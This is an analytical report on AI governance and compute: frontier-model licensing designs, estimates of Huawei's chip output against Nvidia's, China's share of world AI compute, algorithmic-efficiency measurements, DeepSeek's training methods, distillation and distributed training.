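There is no sign that any frontier developer planned to publish its model weights to avoid needing a licence. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to their best models, and giving those models away would cost them far more than applying for licences. Meta was already publishing weights before the rule existed. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which now lead in open models, have good commercial reasons to publish. Many foreign customers, for example, would hesitate to send data to a service in China but will run a Chinese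 model on their own computers.

Published models still weaken other countries' licences because they give users an alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot introduced in July 2026. The evaluators tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. A foreign customer that lost access to an American model could therefore find a substitute, but it would be noticeably weaker. Nobody has measured how many customers switched after Anthropic disabled its models in June.

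### Three licences compared

Suppose an American developer spends $3 billion a year on AI research. It plans a model that needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total. Congress could require one of three licences:

- A release licence, for offering any model above 10²⁶ FLOP to Americans.
- A training licence, for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States.
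- An entity-based licence, for any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and operates or sells in the United States. It would cover the company's training, internal use and releases.

"Open" in the table means that the developer could respond in that way without the licence.

| Response | Release licence | Training licence | Entity-based licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train in the Gulf and sell in the United States | Closed | Open | Closed |
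| Cut training to 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and use more inference | Open | Open | Closed |
| Train at home and use the model only internally | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Move the project to a smaller company | Closed | Closed | Open, unless affiliates count |
| Leave the United States and its market | Open | Open | Open |

The developer could get under the threshold by cutting its reinforcement learning from 3 × 10²⁵ to 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would probably make the model worse, but using more compute at inference could make up for some of the loss. Training in the Gulf would avoid the training licence, but the developer would still need export licences for the chips. Leaving the country altogether would avoid all three licences, but the developer would lose its American customers, and few large developers could do without them.

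The MONITOR Act is closest to the release licence. The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use, and it might limit development inputs, which would bring it closer to a training licence.

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based rules, which would apply to companies that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research or compute. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, so regulators would have few companies to watch. The main weakness is that a large company could avoid the rules by moving work into a smaller one. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue for this reason. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers and make them disclose their ultimate owners, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

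Ownership rules would not help with an independent developer that spent $50 million improving a published model. The developer would be far below the spending limit even if the improved model were dangerous. A release licence could still cover the model if the law counted the compute the original developer had used.

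## Production estimates for China's own AI chips

Chinese developers who cannot buy, rent or smuggle enough American chips can use Chinese ones. Most of these come from Huawei, which designs the Ascend range. The US government cannot stop Huawei from selling chips in China, so it tries to limit the number and quality of those chips by controlling the machines and memory needed to make them.

### What limits production

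SMIC, China's largest foundry, has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet ones and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds time, cost and chances of error. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have advanced lithography machines of its own before 2030 (*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, 2026).

Controls on the older equipment have gaps. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American restrictions six months late or not at all. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile machines.

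Without EUV, SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense until 2030, because both companies are improving.

A designer can compensate with a larger die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−D·A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of dies are good at 137 square millimetres, the size of a phone chip, but only 12 per cent are good at 800 square millimetres on the same process.

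Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. At the same defect rate, 18 per cent of those dies would work. The newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and 35 per cent of those would work. Huawei probably accepted a less powerful chip to get more working chips from each wafer.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest constraint. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is only starting to produce it. Chinese companies raised prices for new AI chips by up to 50 per cent in 2026 as memory became more expensive worldwide, according to the Russian news report *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (CNews, 2026).

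Poor software then wastes some of the finished chips' speed. Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The Ascend version replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei could make with each of its sources of memory. The median total for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s:

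| Memory source | Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The last column roughly divides Epoch AI's total, with each 950 counted as half an H100. That leaves about 0.8 of an H100 for each 910C.

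Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as powerful on average, at 3.9 H100e each compared with 0.59 for Huawei's. In total computing power, Nvidia's output comes to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals.

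Some rows of the table rest on weak evidence. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. To estimate smuggled HBM, Epoch AI assumed that unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors came from illegal sales, and it calls the result highly speculative. The row for Chinese HBM may be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier. But removing that row would only lower Huawei's share of Nvidia's output from 3.8 to 3.3 per cent.

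McGuire reached a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, it would produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The agreement is only modest confirmation, because both estimates use Huawei's and Nvidia's published specifications and draw on SemiAnalysis.

Neither company accounts for all of its country's AI chips. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025. In the US, Google has its own chips, which Broadcom helps make. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the year.

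### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Until recently, Huawei's chips depended heavily on parts from Taiwan and South Korea. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship about 1.3 million Ascend chips over 2024 and 2025. The older 910B contains one processor die and the 910C contains two, so these shipments required roughly 2 million dies. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from Taiwan's TSMC in violation of the export controls, enough to cover both years' production even if many were lost.

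Huawei got much of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Between those dates, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM. China acquired about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Smaller amounts later reached China illegally, some of them attached to chips that did not work.

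Counts of "Chinese" chips combine domestic production with foreign parts that were stockpiled or obtained by evading export controls. ChinaTalk's central estimate of 904,000 H100-equivalents for Chinese-made chips probably includes a good deal of Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory.

### The forecast to 2028

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. It then forecasts what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, assuming CXMT raises its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

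| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Huawei would produce around 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Memory would limit Huawei's production less than before, but Nvidia's chips would have improved faster than Huawei's. Huawei's output would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models than for training them.

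Foreign memory would help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

The forecast of 1 per cent also leaves out chips with slower memory, which account for half of the units in the 2026 estimate. Huawei's published plans do not include more of these chips, but the company could change its plans. Forecasts based on the supply of HBM can fail if engineers find a use for slower memory. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. By early 2026 Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR, which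 uses slower memory to read the user's prompt, the stage of running a model that least needs fast memory.

Huawei has also brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT. It should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. An earlier launch will not help much while there is too little memory to go with the chip.

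### Spare factories and larger systems

Patel and colleagues are much more optimistic about SMIC than about Chinese memory. They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM. That would be about 4 million H100e, or 17 per cent of Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. If they are right, the memory controls are holding back a large industry that could expand quickly once CXMT solves its production problems.

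McGuire doubts that SMIC is that capable. The 950 is less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C, and McGuire suggests that most or all of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips may have come from TSMC. Knowing how many good dies SMIC gets from each wafer would help settle the question, but the company does not publish that figure.

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips so that they work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to connect 8,192. Unlike the chips in Nvidia's rack, those in a SuperPoD can't all exchange data at full speed at the same time, so engineers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Larger systems can make better use of the chips Huawei has, but 1.5 million chips would fill only about 180 SuperPoDs.

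Huawei has done better in its home market. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put Nvidia's share of China's AI computing power at about 90 per cent before the controls. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of that computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This supports the prediction that substitution grows with time, although Huawei's share also rose because Nvidia's lawful sales stopped for a while. China's share of the world's AI computing power fell over the same period.

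### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese chips are much better established for running models than for training them from scratch. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia's.

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported that Ascends had done some of the training, but training has several stages. Pretraining needs constant communication between chips, while much of the later reinforcement learning is running the model many times to produce answers, which is easier for Ascends.

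In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, calculated that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its later training, but found no proof that V4's pretraining ran on them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a project that used a large Huawei Ascend system to adjust all of V4's weights after pretraining.

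On 30 June 2026, the Chinese food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it had trained from scratch on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) called it the largest model trained entirely on Chinese-made chips.

LongCat's training run was smaller than its total number of parameters suggests, because the model uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly the EU's threshold and less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that LongCat beat GPT-5.5 on some coding tests, but Cunningham ranks it below the leading models overall.

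Meituan did not name the chip it used to train LongCat. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports a common guess that it was Huawei's 910C. Cunningham thinks the 910B is more likely because Meituan said each chip had less memory than an Nvidia H800. Either chip could contain TSMC dies and Samsung memory, so LongCat is good evidence that Chinese engineers can train a large model on Huawei-class hardware, but weaker evidence that China can make that hardware without foreign parts.

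Huawei's Ascend chips also lag further behind Nvidia's in training models than in running them. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends when running a model, but eight to ten when training one. The GB300's raw arithmetic speed is only about five times the Ascend's, so H100e figures can overstate Huawei's training capacity by up to a factor of two.

### China's share of the world's computing power

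Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production estimates to estimate how much AI computing power countries have built up since 2022, which annual production does not show. It puts 72 per cent of the computing power added in that time in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's count by owner is lower, with Chinese companies holding about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or just over 5 per cent. That count leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for those would raise the share to about 8 per cent, which is closer to the other estimate. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public.

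Large sites are easier to check because analysts can see their cooling equipment in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans a site in the same region with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Those chips would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, but they are half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

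A data centre that is small by American standards can still be large enough to defeat a policy of denial. If all of Horinger's chips worked on one training run at 30 per cent of their peak speed, the rate Huawei has reported for a smaller cluster, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks, though breakdowns could double that time. American controls have kept China far behind in total computing power, but China can still train models above the thresholds in Californian and European law.

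### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor, a view shared by Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China*. Patel and colleagues reply that China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019.

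Both sides could be partly right, because the American controls work in two ways. Restrictions on finished chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while restrictions on machines and memory limit what Huawei can sell them. China can therefore put more effort into making its own chips and still produce fewer than it otherwise would. Patel and colleagues measure the second effect when they estimate that Huawei could have made over 5 million chips with enough HBM. Their calculation does not measure how many Ascends Chinese companies would have wanted if they could also have bought Nvidia's best chips.

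IFP, an American think tank, argues that selling China more Nvidia chips would do little to slow its own chip industry. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. Beijing can also require companies to buy Chinese. The price rises of 2026 support the first point, and Beijing's delays over H200 imports support the second. But even if Huawei sells everything it makes today, scarcity may speed up later growth, because high profits and large advance orders make it easier to pay for new factories. CXMT's shares rose almost 500 per cent on their first day of trading, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company.

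Equipment spending is some of the best evidence of acceleration. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's purchases of chipmaking tools rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024. Plans made before 2022 are unlikely to explain all of that increase. The October 2022 chip controls may not explain it either, because the United States had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and the AI boom began less than two months after the 2022 rules.

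Researchers could separate these causes better by comparing investment in AI chips with investment in simpler Chinese chips that the controls did not affect. They would also need to compare Chinese AI chip companies with those in countries that could buy from Nvidia freely, to allow for the boom. They could also track private orders for Ascends before and after the sudden H20 ban of April 2025. If orders rose during the ban and fell when sales resumed, the ban was probably creating demand. Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia would make orders after sales resumed harder to interpret.

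The controls may have had a clearer effect on the kind of technology Huawei pursues. It plans to stack layers of circuits, first in phone chips and then, in 2030, in its Ascend range. This would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines, and the US government does not restrict most of the tools that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of such tools, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. The theory of directed technical change would predict such a shift, but Besi's figures do not show how much of the equipment went to Huawei's suppliers.

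## Measurements of how far better methods replace computing power

Better training methods can make up for some of the chips that Chinese developers lack. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Yet the best Chinese models have usually trailed the best American ones by less than a year. Export controls do little to restrict methods, and any developer can use an improvement that another publishes.

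### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means that reaching a given level of capability takes less compute over time. If a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches a two-year-old model trained with 10²⁵, efficiency has improved tenfold, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year. The term usually covers better training data as well as better algorithms.

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They then fitted an equation in which a model's error depends on its size and the amount of training data, with each parameter and token counting for more over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval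 of 5 to 14 months. This is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)), with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar method to a wider range of skills. It places models on a common scale of capability and assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a model's methods. The study estimates k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that developers trained in the same way. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to increase its natural logarithm by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means using e^1.77, or about six times, as much. The study's central estimate is therefore that methods improve sixfold a year.

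A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* did this for many levels and took a subjectively weighted average of the slopes, which gave a 60-fold improvement a year. This is well above the 16-fold improvement given by the median slope in the same study. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 runs roughly from Ho and colleagues' estimate to this one, so it is a spread of published figures rather than a confidence interval.

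### Why the estimates disagree

The main problem is a shortage of data. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so few models can be compared over a long period. A trend line through a handful of models can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of the evidence, gives an example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, which performed about as well but had used roughly five times as much compute. A line through these two models would imply a fivefold gain in efficiency in a month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year, but xAI had probably just used its compute inefficiently.

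In their statistical models, Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make their estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high.

The studies also measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, while later studies partly include the reinforcement learning that follows it. Some studies count distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger models. Distilled models look extremely efficient because the studies leave out the compute used to train the larger models. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

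At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates an improvement of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that chips improve at about the same rate, with the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubling every 1.43 years, or growing about 1.6 times a year. Much of the difference between Gundlach's estimate and the higher ones presumably comes from better data.

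*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the price customers pay to reach a given benchmark score, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the fall is about threefold a year after the study adjusts for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. These figures cover the cost of running models, not training them, so they support the training estimates only loosely.

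Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times. It describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". An improvement of several times a year seems likely, because different methods and examples support it, but any particular number is very uncertain.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some better methods save a larger share of the compute when the training run is larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Hans Gundlach, tested this by training small models with older and newer designs. In one comparison, it measured the transformer, the design behind today's language models, against the LSTM, which it replaced. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued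 to 10²³ FLOP, the saving would be more than 20,000-fold.

Most of this projected gain comes from the switch to transformers and the "Chinchilla" rebalancing of 2022, when developers learned to use more training data relative to model size. Both bring larger gains at larger scale, and the compute budgets of notable models were growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Much of what earlier studies measured as a steady flow of new ideas could therefore have come from using a few ideas on ever larger clusters.

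If this is right, a developer short of chips gains less from better methods than the headline rates suggest. But the study's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it extrapolated the trend across five more powers of ten. It did not test reinforcement learning, and it took its figure for better data from other work. Epoch AI also notes that models improved a good deal in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

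### How quickly a threshold loses its meaning

Suppose a government sets a training threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because a dangerous capability takes that much compute to train. The table shows when the same capability would take less, and how many H100s could then train it in about 290 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Compute needed | At 3 times a year | At 10 times | At 60 times | H100s needed |
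|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Now | Now | Now | 10,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months | 1,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years | 100 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years | 10 |

To keep covering the capability, the government would have to lower the threshold tenfold each time better methods cut the computing power needed by that factor. It would then regulate more and more developers, including universities and small companies. Officials had the opposite problem with the export limits on computers in the 1990s, which they had to keep raising.

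The lower rows are less certain than the upper ones. If many gains appear only at large scale, they are smaller in smaller training runs, and the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would take longer than the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. But even in the slowest column, the fall is fast compared with the pace of legislation. Barnett concludes that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. Restrictions on research would be much harder to enforce, particularly once AI systems can do the research themselves.

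### Who gains most from efficiency

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown make the main argument against the idea that efficiency gains close the gap between developers. They argue that better methods give more people access to existing capabilities, but also let each developer build a better model with the compute it has. The developers with the most compute therefore use the same methods to advance the frontier, and are usually the first to find new capabilities, including dangerous ones. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's old models but not its new ones.

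The argument assumes that both sides get the new methods at about the same time. A developer that keeps its methods secret extends its lead, while a follower that copies them can skip the research needed to find them. The argument also matters less where extra capability adds little. If an older model is already good enough to find flaws in most companies' software, a better model is of little help to defenders unless they can use it to fix the flaws in time.

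Epoch AI looked at ways in which efficiency might favour the side with fewer chips, and thought only distillation clearly helped followers more than leaders. Scarcity encourages developers to take risks on new methods, but most of a developer's compute goes on experiments, and those with more chips can run more of them. They can also pay more, and salaries for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were around twice those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for China's lower cost of living. Leaders can copy followers too, especially when Chinese companies publish their models.

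### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that overcame the controls through ingenuity. It trained its V3 model with less than a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

Much of the saving came from a "mixture of experts" design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, whereas Meta's model uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

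Other methods made up for the H800's slow connections to neighbouring chips, which ran at less than half the H100's speed. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit, and limited how many servers each token could be sent to. This is good evidence that the controls redirected some invention. Mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic are weaker evidence, since American companies were working on both without facing any shortage.

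DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million chip-hours (about 57 days on 2,048 chips) at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said at the time that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including slower models made for China.

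R1, released in January 2025, added reinforcement learning to V3 and came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding. DeepSeek later reported that this stage cost $294,000, mostly on 512 H800s, and that it used older A100s for preparatory work. That figure excludes the cost of training V3. Epoch AI estimates the total training compute, including V3's, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

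V3 was probably not far ahead of the trend. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that training efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and argued that V3 was roughly as efficient as expected for its date. Amodei supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, but the estimates above make his claim plausible. The comparison with Llama also overstates DeepSeek's progress, because Meta had chosen a simple design that needed a lot of compute.

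In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, and attributed half of the shortfall to model design and half to data. A founder might exaggerate a shortage to excuse weaker models, but Liang gave the interview before V3 made DeepSeek famous.

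DeepSeek's success also owes something to the gap in the first chip controls that had made the H800 lawful to buy.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model to produce outputs similar to those a strong "teacher" model gives when it answers questions or works through tasks. The student's developer avoids much of the trial and error it took to create the teacher.

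Epoch AI gives results for smaller models that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1. They started as versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

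The student models kept much more of R1's skill in mathematics than of its scientific knowledge, so a test of mathematics alone would overstate how well distillation works.

About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes only about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model of that size. Distillation took little compute because both R1, the teacher, and Qwen2.5, a good student, had already been trained. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold, and that developers still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

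AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to help create 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

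Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict building competitors with their models' outputs. In 2026 both companies reported that Chinese developers had collected outputs on a large scale, and Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique, and that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. In September, American officials made accusations similar to the companies'.

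People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, data and model design. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation made at most a small contribution to Moonshot's K3, which ranked close to the best American models on several public indexes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at attacking software than on those indexes. A model trained on another model's answers learns best the skills those answers demonstrate, and American companies block many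 requests for help with attacks. Moonshot may also have spent less effort on those skills.

Recent delays suggest that distillation matters to some developers. Z.ai missed its November date for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A developer that relies on distillation to make up for limited computing power becomes dependent on the few American companies that decide who can use the best models to distill from.

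### Training over slow connections

Other methods reduce the need for chips to be close together. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on the same model and combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The groups then share how their copies have changed, average those changes to update a common model, and start again from it. With eight groups, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

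Those experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters. Google researchers have since reported that the method works predictably on models with billions of parameters, and other organisations have tried it over the internet. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using up to 112 H100s on three continents. In 2026 Covenant AI published a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

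By the usual formula, training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP and training Covenant's model took about 5 × 10²³, roughly eight times as much. The larger run was still only a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and a twentieth of what Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. Low-communication training does not reduce the arithmetic required, so a developer still needs just as many chips. If it became practical for frontier models, governments would learn less about who is training what from rules that apply only to large single clusters.

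### The gap between Chinese and American models

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of 7 months, according to Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, gets similar results. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. In cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places its cyber skills six to seven months behind the best closed models.

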